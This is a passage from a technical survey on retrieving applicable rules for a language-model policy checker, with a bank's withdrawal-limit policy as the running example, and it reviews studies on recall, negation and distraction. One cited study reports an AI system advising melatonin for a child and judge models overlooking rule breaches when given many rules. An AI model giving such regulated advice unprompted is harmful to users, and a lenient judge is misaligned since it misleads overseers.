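Whether to keep the original question in the query depends on the search method. For dense search, adding the question to the 72B model's guess lowered recall on ULogic from 64.8% to 41.8%, and on the legal cases from 76.5% to 23.5%. The question's concrete details seem to move the embedding away from the rules. For keyword search, the question can supply words that the guess left out. Searching ULogic by keywords gave 57.2% with the guess alone, compared with 68.9% with the question alone. This is one of several exceptions in Huang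 and colleagues' results to their description of guessing as a consistent improvement over plain search.

Doubling the ULogic library by adding rules with false conclusions reduced recall at rank 1 from 68.9% to 49.0% for plain keyword search and from 30.4% to 20.5% for plain dense search. Recall fell only from 87.6% to 84.3% for dense search with guessing and reordering by the 7B model. Rules in formal logic were harder to find in most of the tests. With the 72B model, guessing and reordering ranked the right rule first in 62.7% of cases when the library was in logical notation, compared with 81.3% when it was in ordinary language.

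### The effect on answers

Huang and colleagues then gave the top-ranked rule to the language model and had it answer the question. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right charge, relation or conclusion. These are the results on the legal cases:

| Rule given to the model | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.5% | 80.1% |
| Top result of plain dense search | 19.9% | 72.9% |
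| Top result of dense search with a guessed rule | 60.2% | 86.8% |
| The same, after reordering | 68.1% | 84.9% |
| The model's own guess, without a search | 64.5% | 84.9% |
| The right rule | 96.4% | 98.9% |

The right rule helped a lot, but plain search made the 7B model much worse. The search ranked the right law first in only 9.0% of cases, so the model usually read a law about another crime and seems to have followed it. GPT-4o, the larger model, was better at ignoring bad results, and its accuracy rose slightly with plain dense search, from 76.5% to 80.7%. A bank that adds an inaccurate rule search to a small model could therefore end up with a worse checker.

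The fifth row calls for caution in reading the others, because the 72B model did exactly as well with its own guess as with the rule found by guessing, searching and reordering. On CLUTRR the difference was also small, 49.6% against 51.1%. In these tests, the search improved the answers little beyond what the model had already worked out by writing the guess. For a check against a rule library, however, the guess is not equivalent to the retrieved rule, because only the retrieved rule gives the verdict support from outside the model.

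### Guesses depend on what the model knows

*Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method of searching with generated text, called HyDE. A language model writes several imaginary documents that answer the query. HyDE averages their embeddings with that of the query and searches for real documents near the average. The imaginary documents may contain false details, but the hope is that most of these are lost when each document is compressed into an embedding. On a set of web searches, HyDE raised a ranking score from 44.5 to 61.3 out of 100, while keyword search scored 50.6.

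The averaging relies on the query having one meaning. If "limit" could refer to the size of a withdrawal or the number of withdrawals per day, the average of several guesses might fall between the rules about size and the rules about number, close to neither.

In *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) checked whether the generated documents contained sentences that followed from the known evidence, using FEVER and two other sets of fact-checked claims. On FEVER, GPT-4o-mini produced such a sentence for 83.5% of claims. For those claims, HyDE found 40.0% of the evidence in its top five results, compared with 23.4% for the remaining claims. A plain search found 26.8% across all claims. This suggests that generated text works largely because the model already knows the answer. The remaining claims may simply be harder, so the lower figure doesn't prove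 that the generated text made their search worse. Yoon and colleagues don't report how a plain search did on those claims alone.

Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) make a better comparison in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*. They divided questions by whether a Llama model could answer them and ran a plain search on each group. For general-knowledge questions that people had typed into Google, adding a generated answer to a dense search raised the ranking score by 2.5 points when the model knew the answer and lowered it by 2.3 points when it didn't. For biomedical questions, the score fell by 1.9 points when the model knew the answer and by 10.0 points when it didn't. Rephrasing the question did less damage than adding a generated answer, probably because it requires less knowledge. When a query had several meanings, generated text helped to find documents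 about the popular meanings but not the others.

This matters for the legal results of Huang and colleagues because China's criminal code is public and large models were very likely trained on it. A law that a model "guesses" may therefore be partly recalled from training. A bank's internal policy is not public, so it is more like the questions that Llama could not answer.

Generated text can also add many unsupported terms to a query. *Tracing and Taming Hallucinated Terms via Subsequence-Association Filtering and Breadth-Aware Selection* (Jaiswal, Uprety and Tiwari, 2026) found that, on average, 57.5 of the 87.2 words and phrases HyDE added to each query had no support in any relevant document. The paper's method keeps only terms that the top results of a first search support, which reduced the unsupported terms to 4.3. This did not improve the rankings, so many of the extra terms were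 evidently harmless. With a stronger retriever, a keyword search that learns how much weight to give each word, generated text mostly made the results worse. On one set of web searches, HyDE lowered the ranking score from 0.73 to 0.62, and the filtered version lowered it to 0.70.

### When the hypothesis is already abstract

A hypothesis such as "an ordinary user may raise their own withdrawal limit" already has the form of a rule, with a type of person, an action and an object. It resembles the guesses in SIAR more than a story about Dana and account 4471. An embedding search should therefore match it to a rule more easily than it matches the questions in Huang and colleagues' tests, although those tests included no hypotheses of this kind.

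The same resemblance creates a risk, because the query now includes the model's assumptions. In the three-number example, if the model's hypothesis is that only staff may change limits, with the embedding (2, 0, 1), the administrator rule's similarity rises from 0.73 to 0.98 and it ranks first. If the hypothesis is instead that customers may change their limits after confirming their identity, with the embedding (1, 2, 0), the administrator rule's similarity drops to 0.36. It still ranks second among the five rules, but in a library of thousands, many rules about customers and identity checks would rank above it. A checker might then return a real rule about identity checks that seems to fit the false assumption.

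In *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on a related task, matching cells in financial tables to entries in a large list of accounting concepts. When the query was the raw table context, the right concept was in the top ten for 24.0% of cells and in the top 200 for 75.2%. With a single structured guess about the cell's meaning, the top-ten figure rose to 35.3% but the top-200 figure fell to 65.7%, because good guesses moved the right concept up the list while bad ones pushed it below the top 200. When the query was the concept's own label and definition, the concept was always in the top ten, so the problem lay in the queries, not the index.

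Their remedy is to have the model make several guesses and to merge the search results by reciprocal rank fusion. For each guess, the model fills in a form with fields such as the type of concept and the period it covers, leaving a field blank if the table gives no evidence for it. A language model then compares the best candidates with each guess, field by field. This raised the share of cells for which the right concept ranked first from 4.1% to 18.5%. Asking the model for more varied guesses was counterproductive because the individual guesses got worse.

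The bank could similarly search with both the original hypothesis and several guessed rules, leaving "who may do this" blank unless the answer is in the app's description. One query should probably ask only about the subject, such as "who may change withdrawal limits", because that wording doesn't presuppose an answer.

### Choosing rules by usefulness

All of these searches start by looking for similarity, but a rule can seem relevant without being useful. In *Co-Adaptive Rule Routing and Constraining for Structured Knowledge Retrieval*, Qi, Han and colleagues (2026) train a system called CoRE to choose rules by their results instead. Unlike the rules in a rule bank, CoRE's "rules" are paths for searching a database of linked records, such as "go from an institution to its authors, then to their papers".

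CoRE has a router, which picks a path for each query, and a separate retriever for each path, which follows it and ranks the records at the end. The training data contains queries with their right answers but no indication of which path to use. Training alternates between the two parts:

1. Each retriever learns from the queries that the router currently assigns to its path.
2. The retrievers try the candidate paths. A path earns a reward of 1 divided by the position of the right answer, so first place earns 1 and tenth place earns 0.1.
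3. The router learns to prefer paths with higher rewards, then reassigns the queries for the next round.

After three rounds, the best version of CoRE ranked a correct answer first for 54.5% of queries, averaged over databases of products, research papers and biomedical facts. The best earlier method averaged 48.9%, although another earlier method did better than CoRE on products. When GPT-5-mini chose the paths from their descriptions and only the retrievers were trained, the average was 19.7%.

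Qi and colleagues examined why a strong language model chooses bad search paths. One query about research papers mentioned both an institution and a topic. GPT-5 sensibly chose a path that used both, but the retriever matched the topic to the wrong records, so the path found none of the right papers. A simpler path through the institution alone ranked two of them second and fourth. GPT-5 chose the combined path in place of the simpler one in 190 queries. In another case, it treated "Seiberg–Witten theory" as ordinary text, and the right paper ranked 110th. A path through the field of that name ranked it seventh.

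A bank that had past hypotheses with known verdicts could train a rule search in the same way, by rewarding the search whenever the checker reached the right verdict using the retrieved rule. But the bank's rule has to justify the verdict, whereas CoRE's paths are only a means of finding an answer. If most past hypotheses about limits were contradicted, the search might be rewarded for returning the logging rule simply because the checker usually output "contradicted" when given that rule. To prevent this, the bank would have to reward the search only for returning the rule an expert had marked as decisive, which requires the kind of labels that CoRE was designed to do without.

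## Applicable rules that the search misses

A checker can fail to find a decisive rule because the library contains no applicable rule, which is a failure of coverage, or because the search didn't return one that the library contains, which is a failure of recall. The two failures look the same in the checker's output. Coverage is the share of relevant cases for which the library has an applicable rule.

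The two failures need different repairs. None of the bank's five rules covers the hypothesis that a customer could get around their limit by opening a second account, so changing the search won't help. Someone at the bank has to decide whether to allow this and then write a rule. If the search misses the administrator rule, the policy needs no change, but an engineer has to fix the search.

A builder needs test cases with known answers to tell which failure has occurred. In *Policy Central*, Baker, Kuo and Pollas (2026) describe a system that looks for sections of a police department's policies that conflict, repeat each other or cover related ground. They tested it on 127 such pairs from about 84 documents and recorded where it lost each pair it missed. The first run lost 67 pairs before any language model compared them, because of faults in the import software, such as letting parts of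 split PDF files overwrite each other and dropping short passages. Repairs raised the share of pairs found from 26.0% to 35.4%. The department had written all of these rules, but they were missing from the searchable copy, which left gaps in the checker's coverage.

Other rules never enter the library because they read like descriptions. For example, the language model that extracted requirements from the police policies skipped "Sworn personnel work ten hours a day, four days a week". *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into automatic checks on an AI agent's actions, extracted candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of an airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of a retail policy. If nobody had encoded a clause, an agent could break it and keep the same compliance score.

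### Why a miss goes unnoticed

A reader can reject an irrelevant rule in the search results but can't see from them that an applicable rule is missing. A top-k search always returns something, so treating "no rule found" as undecided helps only when the checker recognizes that the results aren't useful. With k = 1, the bank's search returns the lowering rule. A checker that reads only this rule might conclude that customers control their own limits and report that the app is working as intended. This incorrect report is more convincing than an empty result because it cites a real rule.

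*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) tests whether coding agents follow a software project's policies, and it includes a partial safeguard. Each automated check first selects the code its rule applies to. If it finds none, the program records the rule as "inapplicable" instead of passed. Selection conditions that are too narrow can still hide violations, so reviewers examine them separately. A bank's checker could similarly report "no conflict with the rules returned" instead of "no conflict". Baker and colleagues warn police departments that a clean report doesn't show that their policies are free of conflicts.

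A missed rule doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. *When Retrieval Metrics Mislead* (2026) reports that retrieved text could still help a classifier when the search had missed the rule marked as governing. That test used stand-ins for rules, not real policy documents. The bank also needs the governing rule because a verdict must cite the rule it is based on.

### When several rules apply

Many hypotheses depend on more than one rule. To check whether a member of staff could raise Dana's limit, for example, the checker needs both the administrator rule and the emergency rule. If the search finds each with probability 0.9, and the two outcomes are independent, it finds both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With five applicable rules, it finds them all with probability

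0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

Average recall is still 90%, but 41% of the checks miss at least one applicable rule. To find all five rules 90% of the time, the search would have to find each one with probability 0.979.

Real misses are unlikely to be independent. The search would find all five rules 90% of the time if it always missed them together, but only 50% of the time if it never missed two at once. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) found that retrievers have predictable blind spots for particular entities. An average of 90% may therefore combine many rules that the search nearly always finds with a few that it nearly always misses. A hypothesis that depends on one of those few would fail however often the bank repeated the check.

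### How many dimensions a search needs

One possible cause of misses is that embeddings contain too few numbers, or dimensions, to separate all the sets of rules that a user might need. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a minimum. Suppose a library has n rules and each search returns k of them. All embeddings have length 1 and d dimensions. For every possible set of k rules, there must be a query that scores each rule in the set at least 2γ higher than every rule outside it. The number γ is the margin, which protects the ranking against small errors. Then

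number of possible sets ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

and therefore

d ≥ ln(number of possible sets) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

The proof shows that queries for different sets must be a minimum distance apart, and that a space with few dimensions can hold only a limited number of such queries. For any two different sets S and T, some rule i is only in S and some rule j is only in T. The query for S scores i at least 2γ above j, and the query for T does the reverse. The inner product of the difference between the queries and the difference between the rule embeddings is therefore at least 4γ. The rule embeddings have length 1, so they are at most 2 apart, and the queries must be at least 2γ apart.

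Balls of radius γ centered on the queries don't overlap, and they all fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, a ball's volume is proportional to its radius to the power d, so the larger ball holds at most ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ of the small ones, which is the limit in the theorem. Some summaries, including the one in *With Argus Eyes*, give a version based on sign-rank, a measure from the theory of communication, instead of a margin.

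A search that returns 10 rules from a library of 1,000 has about 2.6 × 10²³ possible result sets. The natural logarithm of that number is 53.9. For a margin of 0.1, dividing by ln 11 (2.40) and rounding up gives a minimum of 23 dimensions. Even small encoders commonly have several hundred. Returning 100 of the 1,000 rules would raise the minimum to 135. The theorem matters more for huge collections. Returning 1,000 of 10 million documents would need at least 4,257 dimensions, slightly more than the 4,096 of the largest embeddings that Weller and colleagues mention.

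A search may need more dimensions than this minimum. Weller and colleagues also had a program adjust the embeddings directly, without any text, until every pair of documents was the top result for some query. With 100 documents this took more than 18 dimensions, although the theorem's minimum was 4. The curve they fitted to such results implies about 56 dimensions for 1,000 documents. However, a bank needs only a tiny fraction of the possible sets, and *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) concludes that embedding search doesn't need a high dimension for optimal performance. The number of dimensions is therefore unlikely to explain misses in a library of 1,000 rules.

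### Why small collections fail anyway

Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT, in which each document lists things a person likes and each query asks who likes one of them. The small version has 46 documents and 1,000 queries, each with two right answers. Embeddings with 12 dimensions could represent this version perfectly, but the best embedding models found less than 60% of the right documents in their top two results. None solved it even with 20 results per query. In the full version, with 50,000 documents, the models struggled to find 20% of the right ones in their top 100 results.

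The test is unusually hard in one respect, because almost every pair of documents is the answer to some query. Each document also lists up to about 50 unrelated likes, so it resembles the merged "Limits" entry more than a single well-written rule.

Keyword search was nearly perfect on the full version because the queries and documents used the same words. Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version's documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". Keyword search's score fell by more than 89%, while the embedding model Qwen3's score fell by 39%.

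Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, investigated why embedding models retrieve so much less accurately than their number of dimensions allows. They kept the document embeddings fixed and, for each query, used the known answers to compute the best query embedding they could find. These query embeddings reached a recall of at least 95% on nearly all of the 20 datasets, while real encoders rarely exceeded 50% and often stayed below 25%. The document embeddings were therefore good enough for high recall, and the encoders missed documents because they embedded the queries poorly.

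Fine-tuning mostly made the encoders memorize their training examples. On BRIGHT, a collection of questions that often share few words with their answers, a fine-tuned Qwen3 encoder had a recall of 98.2% on training questions and 24.5% on new ones. On LIMIT, its recall for new queries was 6.8%, even though every document they required had appeared in training.

Wikum and colleagues also built an artificial task that a small neural network could solve perfectly but that is extremely hard to learn. A learner that uses only averages over the training data, as much of neural-network training roughly does, would need exponentially many steps to do better than chance. In this task, changing one keyword can completely change which documents are right. Rules share some of this sensitivity, since replacing "lower" with "raise" changes which of the bank's rules decides the case. This doesn't prove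 that real rule libraries are as hard to learn as this task.

The police policies, with 19,737 passages, are a more realistic test. When Baker and colleagues used one rule as the query, the search returned a conflicting rule in its top ten only 57% of the time, compared with 85% for redundant rules. The 57% figure comes from just 14 pairs, each searched in both directions. The search found conflicts between rules with shared wording, such as a 20-hour and a 16-hour minimum for the same thing. It missed a conflict between a rule that narcotics officers never wear uniform off duty and a rule that officers must wear uniform on extra-duty jobs. Neither rule was among the other's 20 nearest neighbors.

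Embedding search can work very well when there are few rules and the queries describe them clearly. *Agentic-ZTA* (2026) tests the search in a system that controls access to computer networks. The test has seven rules and seven queries, and each query describes the condition in one rule. The search ranked the right rule first six times and second once. A language model's hypothesis may not describe the governing rule so clearly, and most libraries contain many more rules.

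### Improving the search

One remedy is to give each text several embeddings. In a multi-vector search, the encoder produces one embedding for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The program compares each query token with every token in the rule and keeps the best match:

score(query, rule) = the average, over the query's tokens, of the highest similarity to any token in the rule

With multiple vectors, a detail such as "raise" contributes separately to the score instead of being blended into a single embedding. In tests by Wikum and colleagues on LIMIT, a fine-tuned multi-vector model found 99.8% of the right documents for new queries, while the single-vector encoder found 6.8%.

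Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, studied queries with m conditions, each of which a document can meet in several ways. They proved that for one family of such tasks, the number of dimensions a single embedding needs grows exponentially with m, while the total size of a multi-vector representation grows no faster than about m⁶. Their proof is about ranking the right documents above the wrong ones, which is what a search needs. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) instead examines how closely a single embedding can approximate multi-vector scores.

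Agarwal and colleagues also built a shopping test called ANDOR. A query might require a product that is black or brown, made of denim or satin, and suitable for the office or the beach. Each test query has seven to nine such requirements, and only two of the 50,000 products meet them all. Many of the wrong products fail just one requirement. Without fine-tuning, the multi-vector model GTE-ModernColBERT had 81% higher recall in its top two results than the best single-vector model. After fine-tuning, its recall was about twice that of two fine-tuned single-vector models.

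The clearest comparison uses Jina Embeddings v4, which can produce either single-vector or multi-vector embeddings. After joint fine-tuning, the multi-vector version's recall was 105% higher than the single-vector version's in the top two results and 62% higher in the top 100. ANDOR resembles rule search, where a rule applies only when a case meets all of its conditions, but in ANDOR the conditions are in the query.

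Multi-vector search needs more storage and computation, but storage is hardly an obstacle for a small library. With 50 tokens per rule and 128 numbers per token, 1,000 rules would take up about 26 megabytes. *NeoMME* (2026) cautions that the proofs and artificial tests don't show that multi-vector search is better for every task.

A second remedy is to combine embedding and keyword search. In the bank's example, reciprocal rank fusion dropped the administrator rule, but keeping the top two results from each search would return all three rules about who may change a limit (the lowering, administrator and emergency rules). In the police policies, replacing embedding search with keyword search hardly changed the share of related pairs found (45.5% against 46.8%). The two methods may still have found different pairs, in which case keeping both sets of results would find more of them.

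The checker can also search with several versions of the hypothesis. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) lists this as one way around the limited capacity of a single embedding. If each of three versions had an independent 70% chance of finding a rule, at least one would find it 97% of the time. But versions written by the same model are likely to share its assumptions. Baker and colleagues had a model write imaginary conflicting rules and used those as search queries. The searches found the right topic but not the right rule, and recall didn't improve.

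The simplest remedy is to return more rules, though this didn't help Baker and colleagues with the police policies. Returning the whole library would guarantee 100% recall but make the search unnecessary.

### Reading the whole library

Weller and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries from the small version of LIMIT in one request, and it answered every query correctly. Like a reranker, the model processed the queries and documents together.

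A library of 1,000 rules with 50 tokens each would be about 50,000 tokens long, which current models can easily accept. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested how well five models found single facts in long texts about a fictional world. On texts of up to about 64,000 tokens, they answered at least 98% of the questions correctly. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku's accuracy fell to 38% when the text had no formatting, but stayed above 80% in the other three formats.

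Finding one fact is easier than keeping track of many rules. Eliav also asked the models to write an essay while obeying 10 to 160 rules, such as including or avoiding particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 94% of its essays when given 10 rules, 24% when given 40, and none when given 80. None of the five models obeyed all 80 rules in more than 2% of its essays. This is partly due to the compounding described earlier, since a model that obeyed each rule 95% of the time would obey all 80 less than 2% of the time.

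Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, used even simpler rules, each an instruction to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, an older small model, could handle 37 or 38 of them and still get 95% of the replacements right. The number fell to 18 or 19 when the text was as dense as possible with words to replace. Kutomanov also describes an earlier test in which the best of 20 models followed only 68% of 500 instructions. When there were many instructions, most errors were omissions.

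Obeying rules while writing is a different task from finding the rules that apply to a case. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) came closer to the bank's problem in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. They asked six models whether 500 conversations with AI systems broke any of 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's guidelines for its models. Each model judged the whole set of rules at once and also judged each rule separately. A model that finds a conversation breaks one rule should also find that it breaks the set. With two rules, the joint and separate judgments conflicted in roughly 10–30% of conversations, and with all 57 they conflicted in 40–80%.

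The models were almost always more lenient when they saw all 57 rules together than when they saw one at a time. In one conversation, an AI system told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw all 57. Liao and colleagues had no answer key, so some of the one-rule judgments may have been too strict, especially for vague rules such as "be warm". But the models also became more lenient about important rules, including one about staying within an agreed scope of action.

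Telling the models to go through the rules one by one in a single request reduced the disagreement for three models and increased it for two. Fine-tuning worked better, lowering Gemma's disagreement rate from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules also helped. The two best rewritten versions stated which rules took priority and added exemptions. They removed the disagreement in 18% and 21% of conversations and introduced it in 4%.

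Models can also overlook rules when they work directly from the original documents. In *RuleTrek* (2026), 11 frontier models had to identify the applicable rules and the dependencies between them. The best, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 62%. The rules that models often missed or misidentified included some as narrow as the bank's emergency rule, such as detailed firewall settings and a game's separate rules for different travel speeds.

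Giving the model fewer requirements at a time can help it find more conflicts. One version of the police system skips embedding search and compares every section of one document with a list of all the requirements in another. Baker and colleagues first gave the model about 6,000 requirements at a time, and the system found 12 of 26 conflicts. With batches of about 1,500, it found 17 but cost 2.3 times as much. After a later change that improved the results for redundant rules, it found 16.

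*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a system that used the smallest possible batch, one rule. It checked 11 loan applications against each of 36 rules, in 396 checks. It correctly marked 11 of 13 known exceptions to the lending policy. In one of the other two cases, the model recognized the exception but marked the rule as satisfied because the application had already disclosed it. The system also found problems that the human reviewers had not marked, such as missing collateral.

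Checking every rule separately is often affordable. In the tests by Baker and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B cost about three cents per 1,000 pairs of rules and detected 23 of the 26 conflicts when given both rules. At that price, a bank could compare a hypothesis with each of 1,000 rules for a few cents, with no risk that a search would miss the decisive one. The model could still misjudge that rule, and making so many comparisons would produce more false alarms.

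The cost matters more for a system that must check its rules at every turn of a conversation. *Signals and Queries* (2026), from the chatbot company Parlant, proposes a small classifier for each policy, trained on examples of queries that should activate the policy and tuned to avoid misses. Running these classifiers costs about 100,000 times less per turn than asking a language model about every policy. Adding or editing a policy doesn't require retraining the other classifiers.

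Any method that reads the rules separately also has to keep exceptions with the rules they modify. The bank can use the links in its library to do this. Liao and colleagues did something similar by including any rules that the rule under review explicitly mentioned, along with general instructions for interpreting the set.

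## Irrelevant rules that the search returns

A top-k search returns k rules for every hypothesis, even when no rule in the library applies. With k = 2, the bank's search would return two rules for the hypothesis about opening a second account, though none of its five rules covers that. A rule is irrelevant if the case doesn't meet its conditions, even if it covers a similar subject. If three rules apply and k = 10, even a perfect search returns seven irrelevant rules along with them, so precision can't exceed 30%.

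A minimum score lets the search return fewer rules. Most of the rules that pass may still be irrelevant, because a large library has far more irrelevant rules than applicable ones. Suppose 3 of a library's 500 rules apply to a hypothesis, and the threshold passes 90% of applicable rules but only 2% of the others. On average, the search returns:

- applicable rules: 3 × 0.90 = 2.7
- irrelevant rules: 497 × 0.02 ≈ 9.9

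Precision is therefore 2.7 / (2.7 + 9.9), or about 21%. Nearly four in five returned rules are irrelevant, although the threshold rejects 98% of irrelevant rules. For 50% precision, the threshold would have to reject 99.5% of irrelevant rules without losing any more applicable ones. In a library of 5,000 rules, of which 3 still apply, the original threshold would pass about 100 irrelevant rules, and precision would be below 3%.

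The search gives low scores to rules about parking or office keys, so they drop out. The 2% that pass are rules about limits, withdrawals and accounts, which are the hardest for a checker to dismiss.

### Right topic, wrong content

A typical false match is on the right topic but differs from the case in a detail that decides whether the rule applies. In the three-number example, the lowering rule ranks first even though it concerns a change in the opposite direction. It is also an exception to the administrator rule, so if the search returns it alone, the checker receives the exception without the rule it modifies.

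| What differs | Case | Irrelevant rule returned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction | Dana asks for a higher limit | Users may lower their own limit |
| Actor | Dana asks for a higher limit | Support staff may raise a limit for 24 hours in an emergency |
| Number | Dana withdraws 8,000 | Withdrawals above 10,000 need two approvals |
| Exception in place of the rule | Support staff raise Dana's limit on an ordinary day | Support staff may raise a limit for 24 hours in an emergency |

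This probably happens partly because training an encoder moves texts about the same subject closer together, and people write about raising and lowering limits in the same manuals and help pages. Changing one word in a sentence usually moves its embedding only slightly, even if the new word reverses the meaning.

### Negation and opposites

In *NevIR*, a test of how search systems handle negation, each item has two documents that differ only in a negation, such as a locked and an unlocked box. There are also two queries, each of which matches one of the documents. A system scores a point only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, so random guessing scores 25%. Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test and added newer models:

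| Type of system | Pairs ranked correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Keyword search (TF-IDF) | 2.0% |
| Multi-vector search (two ColBERT models) | 12.8% and 19.8% |
| OpenAI's large embedding model | 22.6% |
| Best single-vector model (GritLM-7B) | 39.0% |
| Best conventional reranker (Jina) | 65.2% |
| Best language model used as a reranker (o3-mini) | 77.3% |
| People | 100% |

Fifteen of the 16 single-vector models did worse than guessing. A model that misses the negation tends to rank the same document first for both queries, so it gets one right and one wrong and scores nothing, whereas a random order is sometimes right for both. The ColBERT results suggest that multi-vector search, which did well on LIMIT, doesn't solve this problem. Rerankers, which read both texts together, did much better. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

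Fine-tuning on NevIR raised the embedding models' scores to around 50%, but it didn't improve their results on another test, in which the queries exclude something. It could also make ordinary search worse. Van den Elsen and colleagues found that the version of one embedding model that was best at negation had a ranking score of only 0.06 out of 1 on web searches. A version chosen for both tasks scored 0.20 and did only about one point worse on negation.

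Yin, Tang and Du (2026) measured in *CoDeR* how often a document that violates the query's requirement reaches the top two results. They built three test sets with just over 100 queries each. Every query had one document that met its requirement, one that violated it and one that was only on the same topic.

| Search | Opposites | Negation | Exclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword (BM25) | 90.2% | 98.0% | 76.5% |
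| Embedding (BGE) | 81.4% | 90.2% | 69.6% |
| CoDeR | 52.9% | 49.0% | 48.1% |

CoDeR, their own system, adds a second encoder trained on sets of three texts: a query, a document that satisfies it and a similar document that violates it. The ranking combines this encoder's score with the usual similarity score. CoDeR reduced the violations considerably, but a violating document still reached the top two for about half of the queries. This measure is strict because it counts a violation even if the right document is also in the top two. A standard reranker did not reliably move the violating documents down.

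Queries that exclude something cause a related problem. A person who searches for the "location of Friday Harbor Airport without bringing up Dayton International Airport" has to name the airport they don't want, which makes the search more likely to return documents about it. *E-SENS* (Kim, Myung and Han, 2026) tested 3,452 such queries on a collection of 90,406 documents. Across four embedding models, the excluded document appeared in the top five results for 73–89% of the queries.

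Their remedy needs no training. A language model writes a short "trap" query that names only the excluded subject, and the search subtracts part of each document's similarity to it:

score(document) = similarity to the original query − β × similarity to the trap query

With β = 0.3, the excluded document appeared in the top results 30–33 percentage points less often, and the share of right documents found fell by at most 0.7 points. With β = 1, the excluded document appeared only 3–4% of the time, but the search found only 78–84% of the right documents, down from about 94%.

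When a hypothesis is about raising a withdrawal limit, the bank could use "lower a withdrawal limit" as a trap query. This would push the lowering rule down the list, but it might also push down the administrator rule, whose full text mentions lowering as an exception. Kim and colleagues found similar failures, in which the right document mentioned the excluded subject in passing. The bank could reduce this risk by leaving the exceptions out of the administrator rule's search key while still giving the checker the full text.

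A biomedical study shows how easily one can blame embeddings for errors that arise elsewhere. In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) searched for research abstracts that contradict a given claim. Their most elaborate system rewrote each claim in 25 ways, with phrases such as "fails to show", ran an embedding search for each version and ranked the merged results with a scoring formula. It scored 0.023 for contradictions, on a scale where 1 means that a right abstract always comes first. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that negation was indistinguishable in the embeddings.

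Sahoo and colleagues' other results suggest a different cause. A simpler embedding search scored 0.766 when a filter kept only sentences containing one of 23 negation patterns, such as "no evidence of". Keyword search scored 0.750 with the same filter and 0.109 in a version without it. The embedding search had evidently found many of the contradicting abstracts, and the filter picked them out. They suspect that the elaborate system's scoring formula suppressed relevant contradictions.

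This kind of filter would work less well on the bank's policy, because "Only administrators may change limits" forbids Dana's request without using "no" or "not". The `forbidden` field would be more reliable, if the library's records have one.

### Ignored conditions and numbers

Embeddings can also overlook part of a query that contains no negation. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) tests this with 404 short queries and 3,024 image captions, originally in Chinese. Every query-caption pair has a relevance label, so unlabeled correct answers can't explain a poor score. The query "purple flower" returned captions about purple butterflies, and "shopping cart screenshot" returned a screenshot of a ride-hailing app.

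The best of the 11 embedding models scored 86.6 out of 100, while people scored 97.8 on a sample. A small model scored 82.1 on queries that named a single thing and 73.8 on those that added a simple condition. Larger models didn't reliably score higher, since one with 0.1 billion parameters beat one with 1.5 billion from the same series.

Fine-tuning on keywords and summaries from similar captions raised the small model's score from 78.9 to 91.8 but lowered its score on a search of video titles from 69.9 to 65.2. Models trained on keywords sometimes gave too much weight to details. For example, a search for the Chinese edition of the second season of the series *Alone* might match "Season 2" and "Chinese" but miss *Alone*. Similarly, if a bank trained an encoder to match "24 hours" and "emergency", the encoder might start returning emergency rules about building access.

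Numbers are also difficult because a rule's condition may require a comparison. The approvals rule applies to a withdrawal of 12,000 but not to one of 8,000, although the sentences describing them both share the rule's topic and most of its wording. Cosine similarity measures how close the texts are overall, not whether one amount is larger than another. The tests of negation and exclusion above don't measure numeric comparison, and Yin and colleagues say that numeric constraints may need a different kind of training. It is more dependable to store the amount in the rule's record and have a program compare the numbers.

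### How irrelevant text affects the answer

Irrelevant rules can do harm because the checker may not ignore them. Experiments by Huang and colleagues showed that a small model can do much worse with a badly chosen rule than with none.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, developed a way to measure the danger of a single passage. They give a model a question and an irrelevant passage and tell it to abstain if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that it answers anyway:

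distracting effect = 1 − probability that the model abstains

For a bank's checker, abstaining means returning "undecided". If the checker reads only the logging rule and gives a firm verdict on Dana's request 30% of the time, the rule's distracting effect for that hypothesis is 0.3. The measure doesn't show whether the passage misled the model or the model answered from memory, so Amiraz and colleagues use it mainly to compare passages for the same question.

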